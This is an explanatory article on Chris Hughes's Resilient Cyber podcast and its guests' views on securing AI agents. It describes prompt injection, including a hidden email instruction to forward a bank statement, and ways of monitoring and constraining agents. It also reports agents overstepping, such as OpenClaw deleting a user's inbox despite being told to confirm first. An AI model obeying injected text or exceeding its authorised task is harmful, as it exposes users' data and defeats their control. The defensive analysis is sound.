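# Chris Hughes's Resilient Cyber podcast interviews on AI security

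## The podcast, its host and its early episodes on language models

Resilient Cyber is a cybersecurity interview podcast that Chris Hughes, an American security practitioner and author, has hosted since February 2021. In most episodes he interviews one guest, usually a researcher, company founder or head of security, and occasionally a current or former official. Many episodes since the summer of 2024 have dealt with artificial intelligence. The first of these were about how to secure language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Later episodes covered AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions, such as running code or sending email, with little human input. Guests disagree about how to limit what agents can do, whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and who should be held responsible when AI systems cause harm.

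Hughes came to AI security through government computing. According to his Aquia company biography, *Chris Hughes*, he served in the US Air Force, then worked as a civilian for the Navy and for FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services before agencies use them. He co-founded Aquia, a security firm, and led it as chief executive. He was also a Cyber Innovation Fellow at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, where he worked on the software supply chain. His first two books, *Software Transparency* and *Effective Vulnerability Management*, deal with knowing what a piece of software contains and deciding which of its flaws to fix first, and both problems recur in the AI episodes. A third book is called *Securing Agentic AI*.

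Hughes also contributes to the field's standards. OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security risks, published its first Top 10 for AI agents at the end of 2025. Hughes wrote in his Resilient Cyber newsletter, *Week of January 27, 2026* (2026), that he sat on the list's review board.

His main job changed at about that time. In late 2025 an episode of another podcast, *Defending Your Cyber Systems and Your Mental Attack Surface with Chris Hughes*, still introduced him as Aquia's co-founder. In January 2026 he announced in Resilient Cyber (2026) that he had become vice-president for security strategy at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity's undated staff page, *Chris Hughes*, gives him the same title and describes his time as a chief executive as past experience. Another undated profile, *Chris Hughes* by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry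 body, mentions neither company and presents him simply as the founder of Resilient Cyber. The Zenity job is therefore the latest that can be dated to a month.

The podcast initially covered subjects other than AI. Its first episode, on 28 February 2021, dealt with human factors and with chaining small software flaws into a larger attack, and the rest of that spring's episodes covered cloud computing, government authorisation and the security workforce, as Hughes's *Archive* shows. By May 2026 the radio.se listing of Hughes's *Resilient Cyber* had reached 208 episodes. The episodes are short for interviews. In CastFox's *Resilient Cyber*, a directory entry covering the 25 episodes from late September 2025 to 1 May 2026, run times mostly fall between 19 and 45 minutes, with a median of about 29. At the start of July 2026 the newest episode in the Audible listing of Hughes's *Resilient Cyber*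 was an interview with the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin, dated 27 June.

Hughes also publishes long essays and a weekly newsletter, which reached issue 104 on 2 July 2026. His own views are easier to find in these than in the podcast interviews, where he mostly asks the questions.

### Basic concepts

Much of the talk about agents concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white type on a white background to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The user doesn't see the instruction, but the assistant reads it and may send the statement if it has permission to send email.

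Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's message as one run of text, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, and many people have since compared the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form. Resilient Cyber relayed a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre against that comparison. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by specifying which part of a database's input is a command and which is data, but nobody has a dependable equivalent for language models. The Centre prefers an older term, "confused deputy", which describes a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Hughes added that OpenAI had conceded the problem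 may never be solved for language models in their current form.

Even if the trick can't be ruled out, least privilege, isolation and non-human identities can help keep the damage small. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, so an assistant that only summarises email would not be allowed to send it. Isolation means running a program inside a container, virtual machine or operating-system limit that it cannot override, so a hijacked agent can reach only what is inside with it. A non-human identity is an account or credential for software rather than a person. An agent with its own account leaves a separate trail, and an administrator can shut it off without locking out its user.

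The remaining terms concern flaws in ordinary software. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, and an exploit is a working way of abusing it. Most vulnerabilities that researchers report get an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue, which grew by more than 48,000 entries in 2025. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds or exploits it. Time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability's public disclosure and its first known exploit.

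### From language models to agents

Four of the twelve episodes in Hughes's *Podcast* index between 7 July and 1 October 2024 were about AI, and all four appeared within six weeks. Chloe Messdaghi discussed AI security and the threat landscape on 19 August, and Steve Wilson discussed the secure adoption of generative AI on 28 August. Christina Liaghati covered threats to AI systems on 6 September, and Helen Oakley covered the AI supply chain on 26 September. The other eight episodes were about recruiting, endpoint protection, startups and other usual topics. The index gives only a title and a line or so about each AI interview, so it shows which subjects Hughes thought worth asking about in 2024 but not what the guests argued.

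Wilson led the OWASP project that ranked the main risks of applications built on language models and put prompt injection first. Liaghati worked on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, maintains ATLAS and modelled it on its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. Its entries include corrupting the data a model learns from, feeding a model inputs designed to make it misclassify them, and copying a model by sending it many queries and recording the answers.

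Oakley's subject was closest to Hughes's first book. A company that builds a product on a downloaded model takes on whatever went into that model, including its training data, code libraries and any tampering. One proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a list of the models, data and software components that make up an AI system. Software buyers had already begun to ask their suppliers for similar lists, and the AIBOM extends the practice to AI. Hughes returned to the topic in 2025 with Daniel Bardenstein, co-founder of Manifest Cyber.

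Prompt injection is still on that agenda, but some of the more exotic threats have been slower to appear. In Resilient Cyber in January 2026, Hughes endorsed another writer's observation that many risks peculiar to AI, such as model poisoning, had not yet shown up on anything like the scale of ransomware. He expected the real incidents to come from old failings in new tools, because companies don't know which AI systems they run or what those systems can access. This is one practitioner's view, and he gave no count of incidents, but it suggests treating the 2024 catalogues as lists of possible problems that aren't ranked by frequency.

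Early in 2025 the podcast turned to the risks of companies giving such models to their staff. Sounil Yu, of the startup Knostic, discussed need-to-know access. An assistant that searches company files can usually draw on everything its user has permission to open, which in most firms is far more than the user's job requires. Asking it a question can now reveal a salary spreadsheet that nobody would have stumbled on in a shared folder. Need-to-know access applies least privilege to the assistant's answers as well as to files. Elad Schulman, of Lasso Security, discussed securing language models in business use more broadly, and Walter Haydock discussed governance.

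By the middle of the year, most of the AI episodes were about agents. Christian Posta explained the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and how it affects the management of accounts and permissions. Michael Bargury of Zenity discussed securing agents in companies in "The AI Agent Security Imperative", and Alon Jackson of Astrix Security covered the same subject in another episode. Hughes later repeated Steve Giguere's summary that 2024 was the year of AI that answers and 2025 the year of AI that does. Much of the show's coverage in the spring of 2026 was about attacks on coding tools, limits enforced by the operating system and delegated authority. The show also kept covering subjects other than AI, including FedRAMP, security budgets and post-quantum cryptography in the autumn of 2025.

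### What kind of evidence the interviews are

The show notes Hughes publishes to summarize each episode are the most convenient written record of his guests' views, but they vary a good deal. Many from 2025 only list topics, often in the future tense ("We will discuss the latest developments"), as if he had drafted them before the recording. These are evidence only of the questions, not of the guests' answers. Notes from early 2026 onward are much fuller, and those for Gamblin's June episode list ten separate claims, several with figures. Others fall in between. The notes for Stanislav Fort's February 2026 episode, on finding vulnerabilities with AI, list takeaways such as "AI can help secure open source projects effectively" but don't attribute them to either Fort or Hughes.

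Figures in the notes need particular care because the notes don't show how they were calculated. On 15 June 2026 Hughes reported from his interview with Patrick Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, that security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub were up 470 percent for the year to date. Gamblin's figure twelve days later was 449 percent. The two men may well have measured different periods, and they agree that the rise is very large, but a reader who wants to use either number needs to check the underlying data.

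Some recordings are too short to be much help. The episode with Sergej Epp, who built a public tracker of time to exploit called the Zero Day Clock, is listed in the directory at 5 minutes 17 seconds, and the one with Manish Shah, chief executive of Project VAIL, at 1 minute 3 seconds. Hughes's notes for both describe full-length conversations, so the audio files are presumably excerpts or faulty uploads. The Apple Podcasts page for Hughes's *Resilient Cyber* has no transcript that would settle this and no statement on whether a company paid for an episode.

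At least thirteen of the 25 episodes from late September 2025 to 1 May 2026 featured someone who founded, ran or worked for a company selling security or compliance products. These guests often described problems that their companies' products address. Shah argued that most organisations can't tell which AI model is running in their systems, and his company sells a way to identify it. Ron Bennatan of Varonis, which sells data security, argued that the data layer gives the most durable signal in AI security. Richa Gual, who runs the compliance software company Complyance, described compliance as stuck with static documents and rubber-stamp audits. In the episode notes, Hughes relays the claim that her customers use AI agents to cut manual compliance work by 70 percent, but doesn't explain how the reduction was measured.

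Guests with something to sell can still be right. People sometimes start companies to fill a gap they have noticed, in which case their conviction came before the product. Their accounts of a problem are often useful because they see many customers' systems, but their accounts of the remedy deserve more suspicion. A short interview with the seller seldom includes a trial against a rival product, or against free measures such as removing permissions that an agent doesn't need. Guests with less to sell provide a useful check. Ari Marzuk, a Microsoft employee who found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, recommended ordinary isolation above everything else. Karl McGuinness, who writes on digital identity, discussed the arguments against his own proposal for controlling agents' authority.

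Hughes has commercial interests of his own. His newsletter, Resilient Cyber, takes sponsors and was seeking them by November 2024, when it advertised a reach of over 7,000 subscribers. It advertised 40,000 a year later and 31,000 in January 2026, so the audience figures are rough at best. His bigger interest is Zenity, which he joined a few months after Bargury, its co-founder and technology chief, was a guest on the podcast. Fortune's *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million round to police AI agents* (2026) describes the company as setting itself apart by monitoring what agents do in real time, whereas most AI security has screened users' requests or audited models' output afterwards.

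Hughes announced his move to Zenity and promised readers that "None of this will change my Resilient Cyber work". There is no sign that Zenity steers the show. Still, in the same issue as the announcement, he predicted that the real trouble with AI would come from a lack of "governance, inventory, visibility, posture and runtime defense", and he praised Zenity's product in nearly the same words. He may have joined because he already held this view. His enthusiasm for monitoring agents at runtime deserves about as much weight as any other vendor's.

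Another weakness of the format is that Hughes usually talks to one guest at a time, or to two from the same company, so guests face an objection only if he raises it. In March 2026 Epp warned that attackers now exploit flaws within two days while most organisations take weeks to patch. In separate interviews in June, Niels Provos, a former head of security at Stripe, called the alarm over AI-found vulnerabilities overstated, and Gamblin thought the exploitable risk had stayed roughly flat.

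## How to limit what AI agents can do

An AI agent usually runs with all of its user's access, and it reads text that strangers can write, such as emails, web pages and comments on code. A coding agent started from a developer's terminal can open any file the developer can, including the keys to the company's cloud account. Through prompt injection, a stranger can in effect get that access too. Simon Willison calls a common version of this risk the "lethal trifecta". Krebs on Security (2026) explains his rule that an attacker can steal private data from any agent that has access to it, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. Agents can also do damage without an attacker, by going further than their users intended.

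Hughes's guests mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether the main limit should be around the program, on the authority it receives or on the data it accesses.

### Isolation

Ari Marzouk (spelled Marzuk in the show notes) talked to Hughes in February 2026 about a class of vulnerabilities in AI coding tools that Marzouk calls IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program for writing and running code. The makers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and similar products added agents to IDEs that were not designed for them, so features that were safe enough when a person used them could now leak files. According to Resilient Cyber, Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which have CVEs. Because many of the tools share the same underlying IDE, he regards these as a common design problem. He expects the same problem in cloud environments and in the systems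 that build and release software.

After isolation, his first choice, Marzouk recommends secure defaults that users can't easily override, and then company-wide monitoring. The best argument for putting isolation first is that it works even if nobody notices the attack. (Doug Merritt of Aviatrix makes a similar case for containing intruders on company networks.)

Luke Hinds, who created the software-signing project Sigstore, took the argument further in the spring. As summarised in Resilient Cyber's *Your AI Agent Is Running As Root*, he holds that system prompts and guardrails inside the application fail as security boundaries. A system prompt contains the model's standing instructions, but it is just more text to the model. Guardrails in the application are weak because code can sometimes get around a sandbox that runs at the same level as the code, as Hinds wrote under the name decodebytes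 in *Show HN*, where he announced his own tool, nono.

Nono relies instead on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or network connection. The user specifies which folders the agent may use, and the kernel blocks access to the rest. Hinds explains in *Introducing nono* that not even nono can lift the restrictions once they apply, and any program the agent starts inherits them.

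Some experimental evidence supports putting the limit outside the agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave some coding agents a 278-word file of rules and planted temptations in their work, including a destructive shortcut and a hidden instruction. A gate, a simple filter with no model in it, stood between the agents and the service they were using. In 90 runs with the gate, agents attempted something forbidden five times (three without the rules file and two with it), and the gate blocked every attempt. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file helped. Because of a setup mistake, Dhuri also never tested the file without the gate for three of the four temptations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that gates work than that written rules don't.

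Developers write many rules that nothing enforces. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close a match Yan required. A developer can block a named command, but a rule against putting customer secrets in logs depends on the model to identify what counts as a secret. This supports Hinds's complaint about prompts, but it is also a problem for his remedy, because many of the rules people care about are hard to express as a list of permitted files and connections.

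Isolation also does nothing about access that the agent legitimately has. As Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out, an agent with too many permissions still holds every key it received when it runs inside a container. By July, Hinds had added a feature to deal with this. Each tool the agent uses gets a stand-in for the real credential, and a trusted program outside the sandbox inserts the real one only into requests to approved services. The tool's authority expires when its task finishes. Nono is still an isolation product, but this part of it is about how much authority to hand over and for how long, which is where the identity specialists start. (Whether anyone should trust the code an agent writes inside its sandbox is a separate question, and Jack Cable's subject.)

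### Identity and delegation

Alon Jackson of Astrix Security wants companies to find the agents they already have, secure them, and deploy new ones through a central "Agent Control Plane". According to Resilient Cyber, he thinks agents will worsen companies' existing problem with stolen credentials, because each new agent brings more accounts and keys to manage. Christian Posta takes a similar approach in his webinar *Authentication and Authorization Patterns for Agents and MCP*, which covers giving agents their own identities, delegating a user's authority to them, and asking for further consent when needed.

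In the May 2026 Resilient Cyber interview *Identity as Infrastructure in the Agentic Era*, Karl McGuinness argues that giving agents separate identities doesn't address the main problem. Login and permission systems were built for people, who are present while they work, act at human speed and naturally limit what they do. None of this is true of agents. Better passwords and narrower permissions don't make up for the difference, because the system still doesn't check whether the agent is doing what its user approved.

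Programs usually get access to one another through OAuth, the standard used when an app requests permission to see your calendar. In *Mission-Bound OAuth*, McGuinness writes that OAuth is good at deciding what to allow at a given moment, but agents need authority that lasts through a task and ends with it. He proposes a "Mission", a lasting record of the purpose the user approved, how far the agent may pass its authority on, and when that authority ends.

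Suppose Maria asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under $900. Her Mission might let the agent read her calendar for that week, search for flights and hotels, and pay for one of each. The agent needs access tokens, which are temporary digital passes. The server that issues them ties each one to the Mission.

Partway through, the agent looks for Maria's bank records to find out what she normally spends on hotels. If she connected her bank for another purpose months ago, an ordinary agent may already hold a valid token and can go ahead. With a Mission, the server can refuse to issue a token for the bank because Maria approved a booking, not a review of her finances, so the agent has to ask her. The Mission ends once the trip is booked, and someone who hijacks the agent that evening can't use it to get new tokens.

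A $25 airport lounge pass is a harder case. Suppose the airline sells one on the same site as the flight, the agent has a token that allows payments to that airline up to $900, and there is enough money left in the budget. Maria never asked for a lounge pass, but the token would cover it. To prevent the purchase, somebody has to write the Mission more precisely beforehand or check each purchase. *OAuth Mission* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from July, leaves checking each action to a separate, optional layer. A more precise Mission can also block a purchase Maria wants. If the airline cancels her flight, she may well want the agent to buy a more expensive ticket that the Mission rules out.

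In an essay against his own proposal, McGuinness concedes that turning what a user approved into exact authority is much harder than the OAuth parts, and that real agents may be messier than his design assumes. He also worries about making the token server responsible for too much. In a later essay, quoted in MCP Dev Summit's *From Scopes To Intent*, he advises people to "lead with containment" when nobody knows an agent's path in advance, and to treat the Mission more as a governance record than as a guarantee of safety. That starting point is close to Marzouk's answer, though McGuinness argued harder for delegation than any other guest.

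### Protecting data and judging intent

James Rice of Protegrity, a data-security company, recommends protecting the data itself. According to the notes for his February 2026 interview, in Audible's *The 350 Million Problem* (2026), data now moves between cloud services, models and agents, so defences around any one system don't protect it once it leaves. His techniques include tokenization, masking and format-preserving encryption. Tokenization replaces a value such as a card number with a meaningless stand-in, unrelated to the access tokens above. Masking hides sensitive values. Format-preserving encryption encrypts a number as another in the same format, so software expecting a card number still works.

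Maria's agent could fill in the airline's form with a stand-in for her passport number, and a trusted system could substitute the real one at the last step. Someone who hijacked the agent then couldn't steal the number from it. This approach has an advantage over the others because it still helps after they have failed. But an agent needs to read a contract to summarise it, and scrambling data doesn't stop the agent from deleting a file or buying the wrong ticket.

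Ron Bennatan of Varonis also starts from the data. In his May 2026 interview, listed in Audible's *AI Is Winning the Cyber Arms Race* (2026), he predicted that agents would soon account for 99 percent of companies' data access. He pointed out that an agent has no salary and no fear of being fired, so catching it after the fact is less useful than catching an employee. He therefore wants to prevent harmful actions by analysing the agent's intent at machine speed, including by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works).

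Anthropic has built a system that does part of this job. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, a classifier, to decide whether the agent's actions fit what the user asked for. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's own explanations are hidden from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When the engineers put those explanations and the output of the agent's tools back in, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far. This suggests that the user's request and the agent's actions are better evidence of intent than the agent's explanations. It doesn't rule out Bennatan's idea, because Anthropic still considers reading an agent's reasoning a useful complement.

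### Whether human approval works

The simplest limit is to have the agent ask before it acts. In Marzouk's tests, attacks still leaked data with approval controls and previews of changes enabled. That is a fault in the tools, and their makers can fix it. Marzouk also worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts because there are so many. An agent may take hundreds of actions, and developers eventually switch to "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do everything without asking.

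*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

Anthropic has the most direct evidence on how well people review permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well people review them. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The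 refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Hinds's episode cites a less favourable figure for auto mode, whose classifier let through 17 percent of the actions it should have stopped (the false-negative rate). Anthropic measured this rate on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, so it amounts to about nine misses. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate was 5.7 percent. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

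The newer result implies a miss rate of 11 percent, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17 percent because the testers' commands were obviously dangerous. The 52 earlier actions came from an agent trying to be helpful, which made them harder to judge. An independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found that auto mode missed most of the actions it should have blocked.

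Hinds is right that a model reviewing another model isn't a firm boundary, and Anthropic itself recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes. But most people don't review carefully, and the classifier looks good compared with what they do in practice. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and its testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. But I think the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for that alone to explain.

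People supervise agents better when the questions are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. One group of 34 read plain-language descriptions of 18 actions and decided on each one separately. They blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. Of the 34, 23 refused a $25 lounge pass, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport. Another group set standing rules in advance and did worse. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

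Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this, with users rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Approval seems worth keeping for a few decisions that a person can understand, if someone picks the right ones. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), reducing the number of approval prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

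Claude Code, at least, has moved away from asking permission for everything. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) object that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over.

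### Least privilege for unpredictable agents

Bennatan argues that least privilege is fundamentally harder with agents, because nobody can set the right permissions in advance for a system whose decisions aren't fixed. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent released in November 2025, is a good test of this because it is most useful with access to everything. It runs on the user's own computer and can manage email, run programs and send messages without waiting for a request.

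Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. In posts quoted by Krebs on Security, he said an outsider who reached a misconfigured panel could read every credential the agent used, read months of private messages, and change what the owner saw. He also showed how easily an attacker could spread a tampered add-on through OpenClaw's public library. The open panels were a conventional configuration mistake that had little to do with agents' unpredictable decisions, but the agents' broad access made the mistake much more damaging.

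Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, ran into this unpredictability when she told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A virtual machine wouldn't have protected her messages if the agent inside it still had permission to delete them. An account that could read and label mail but not delete it would have protected them, without anyone having to foresee what the agent would do. Bennatan's objection is therefore too strong. Least privilege requires deciding which outcomes to rule out, and that can be possible even when nobody can predict the agent's next step. The drawback is that Yue's agent could no longer clear out her inbox when she wanted it to.

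*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this trade-off. The study used 600 written tasks from an invented company to compare limits based on an employee's department with limits tailored to each task. Department limits removed 27.9 percent of the unnecessary exposure, weighted by risk. Adding a small model that predicted from each task's text which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4 percent. But 21 percent of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the maximum Noyan had set for practical use. The method also needs a trustworthy description of the task at the start, which an assistant like OpenClaw often won't have because it is always on and acts on its own initiative.

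Even well-chosen permissions don't fully limit an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task, as with Maria's lounge pass. Michael Bargury's 2025 interview is of little help here, because Hughes's notes in *The AI Agent Security Imperative* mention that Bargury and Zenity had disclosed vulnerabilities in agents but don't describe them.

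Hughes reported in Resilient Cyber (2026) that the research firm Gartner had told companies to block OpenClaw and replace any credentials it had accessed. O'Reilly thought people would adopt such agents whatever the risks, so he instead joined the project to help secure it, and Hughes praised him for doing so. In the same issue, Hughes supported giving agents their own identities and access that is narrow, temporary and easy to revoke.

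### Hughes's case for checking each action

Hughes explained how to limit AI agents most fully in Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the Case for Standardizing*, on 13 May 2026. AARM (Autonomous Action Runtime Management) is a proposed standard that Herman Errico published in February. The Cloud Security Alliance now hosts the AARM working group and lists Hughes as a co-chair. He is therefore promoting a project that he helps run and that is close to his employer's business.

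A system that follows AARM intercepts every action before it takes effect. It checks the action against fixed rules, the user's original request and a record of what the agent has done so far. It can then allow the action, block it, modify it, ask a person, or hold it until more information is available. Some actions, such as deleting a production database, can be forbidden outright. Others are allowed or not depending on what the agent has already done. Emailing a customer's details to an outside address may be normal, but not straight after the agent has searched the whole customer database.

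Hughes shares Hinds's distrust of prompts, and cites research in which agents followed policy 48 percent of the time on their own and 93 percent of the time with an outside monitor. He also thinks that asking for approval of everything becomes "theater", and would ask only in ambiguous cases. But he disagrees with relying only on the kernel. Kernel controls can detect that a program is opening a file, but not whether this has anything to do with what the user wanted, and they aren't enough on their own for full compliance with AARM.

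The weakest part of the proposal is its method for working out what the user wanted. AARM measures how far an action has drifted from the original request by comparing their meanings numerically. This should work fairly well against a crude hijacking, as when an agent told to summarise quarterly revenue starts sending financial records to an unknown address. It is less promising against an overeager agent, whose unrequested actions tend to resemble the task. For example, the lounge pass that Maria didn't ask for is very close in meaning to a trip to the airport.

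## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

An AI system that finds a flaw in a program is equally useful for fixing the flaw and for exploiting it. Hughes's guests broadly agree that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders can do more with the results.

### The case for attackers

Sergej Epp, head of security at the cloud-security company Sysdig, became alarmed after a weekend experiment. According to the notes for his March 2026 episode, *Before the Breach*, he had no professional background in vulnerability research, but within a few hours he was finding zero-days in major security projects using AI models and some simple supporting code.

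Epp explains this with what he calls the "Verifier's Law", an idea he credits in *Winning the AI Cyber Race* to the AI researcher Jason Wei. Under this law, the easier it is to check the results of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Attacks are easy to check because an exploit either gives the attacker control of the machine or it doesn't. An AI system can therefore try thousands of variations and keep the ones that work.

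Someone trying to spot intruders rarely gets such a clear answer. Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of malicious events and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will catch nearly all ten but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. An AI system can't learn much from those alerts until a person has worked out which ones were real.

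This argument is convincing about detecting intruders, but less so about finding flaws in one's own software, because a developer who tries an exploit on their own program learns whether it works as quickly as an attacker does. Epp cites rising scores in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge as evidence that "offense is winning", but the contestants built their systems to find and patch flaws.

Epp thinks defenders can improve their position by creating tests with clear answers, such as by planting fake passwords that no legitimate user would touch or replaying known attacks to see whether their alarms go off. In the podcast he adds that defenders know their own systems, so they can notice when an AI-driven attack tries to use an account that doesn't exist. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Matthias objects that many intruders log in with valid credentials and use ordinary administrative tools,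 so they break no rule that a test could check.

Doug Merritt, chief executive of the cloud-networking company Aviatrix, describes finding and exploiting flaws as a search task that gets cheaper as computing gets cheaper, according to Audible's summary of his June 2026 interview. Patching doesn't speed up in the same way, because any patch can break something and companies have to test it first. He would therefore spend more on limiting how far an intruder can move. Companies have long struggled to do this across tens of thousands of connected systems, but he thinks AI now makes it practical by working out which systems need to communicate.

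Niels Provos told Hughes that the alarm over AI-found vulnerabilities was overstated, but he agrees with Merritt about patching. *The Day After the Zero-Days* (Provos, 2026) describes a bug he introduced into the OpenBSD operating system in 1998. Nobody noticed it until Anthropic's Mythos model found it in April 2026. Provos then reproduced the result with less capable models and his own open-source software, for tens to low hundreds of dollars per audit. He recommends blocking outgoing connections by default, because many intruders need the compromised machine to download the rest of their tools. In his analysis of public breach reports, three controls of this kind would have impeded about 65 percent of the incidents.

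It is less certain how soon attackers can match the best models. The security company Semgrep tested five models on flaws that Mythos had found, and Resilient Cyber reported that none found the flaws without very revealing hints. Merritt's advice is sound either way, because containing intruders helps defenders no matter which side is better at finding flaws.

### The case for defenders

Stanislav Fort co-founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. Audible's listing for his February 2026 interview describes zero vulnerabilities as "an aspirational yet achievable goal". AISLE's best evidence comes from OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. According to Hughes's "Vulnpocalypse" essay in Resilient Cyber, AISLE found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed in January 2026. Some had been in the code for decades, despite audits and years of automated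 testing.

Fort's hope is most plausible for a program like OpenSSL, which changes slowly and has expert maintainers. Each flaw they remove leaves one fewer for attackers to find. But the number of flaws falls only if developers fix them faster than they introduce new ones, and AI now writes a great deal of new code.

Tanya Janca, another guest, trains developers in secure coding and offers a free library of prompts meant to make AI assistants write safer code. In April 2026 she argued that many so-called supply-chain attacks begin when someone compromises a developer, so better code alone won't stop them. In May, Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, discussed the widening gap between finding flaws and fixing them, but the notes for her episode list only topics, not her conclusions.

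DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest to see whether AI could do the fixing as well. Andrew Carney managed it and talked to Hughes soon after the final in August 2025, though Resilient Cyber (2025) describes only the subject of the interview. The results are in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Seven teams' systems worked without human help on 54 million lines of real open-source code, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier they had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The average patch took 45 minutes, and a task cost about $152. (DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so older accounts, including Epp's, have lower percentages.)

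The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for Java programs. The teams patched none of the six real flaws in C, the language used for much of the world's oldest and most critical software. The contest showed that AI could find and patch flaws cheaply, but the evidence was much weaker for the code that worries Fort most.

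Firefox provides stronger evidence from ordinary use. In one April 2026 release, its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos had found. Hughes compared this with about 73 high-severity vulnerabilities fixed in all of 2025, although the 271 weren't necessarily all high-severity. The release still shows that a well-staffed team can fix many AI-found bugs at once.

### The Zero Day Clock

Epp built the Zero Day Clock, a public website, to show how little time defenders have. For about 3,500 vulnerabilities that have both a CVE and evidence of exploitation, it counts the days from the CVE's publication in the US government's National Vulnerability Database to the first sign of exploitation. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* explains that 74 percent of the exploitation dates come from the company VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws and 7 percent from a similar one run by CISA. The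 other 19 percent are dates when someone published exploit code, which the site uses mainly to fill gaps before 2022.

Suppose attackers first exploit a flaw 36 hours after its disclosure, and a company patches it at the end of a 30-day cycle. The company would be exposed for 28.5 days, compared with 12.5 days on a 14-day cycle. If the attacks began three days before disclosure, the 30-day cycle would leave 33 days of exposure, and faster patching couldn't prevent the first three.

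Zero Day Clock has changed how it handles exploits that precede disclosure. According to an earlier description, the site set negative times to zero before calculating the median. It now keeps them, except those below minus 180 days, which it drops because they probably come from CVEs assigned long after the event. It counts an exploit on the day of publication as zero, and uses "zero-day" for every flaw with a time of zero or less. This is broader than the usual meaning, because a patch may already be available on the day of publication.

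Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives these results, grouped by the year in each CVE's number. The mean excludes the highest and lowest 5 percent of values.

| Year | Median days to exploit | Exploited by the day of publication | Mean days to exploit | Flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 19% | 830 | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 22% | 613 | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 23% | 487 | 359 |
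| 2021 | 68 | 31% | 304 | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 34% | 263 | 450 |
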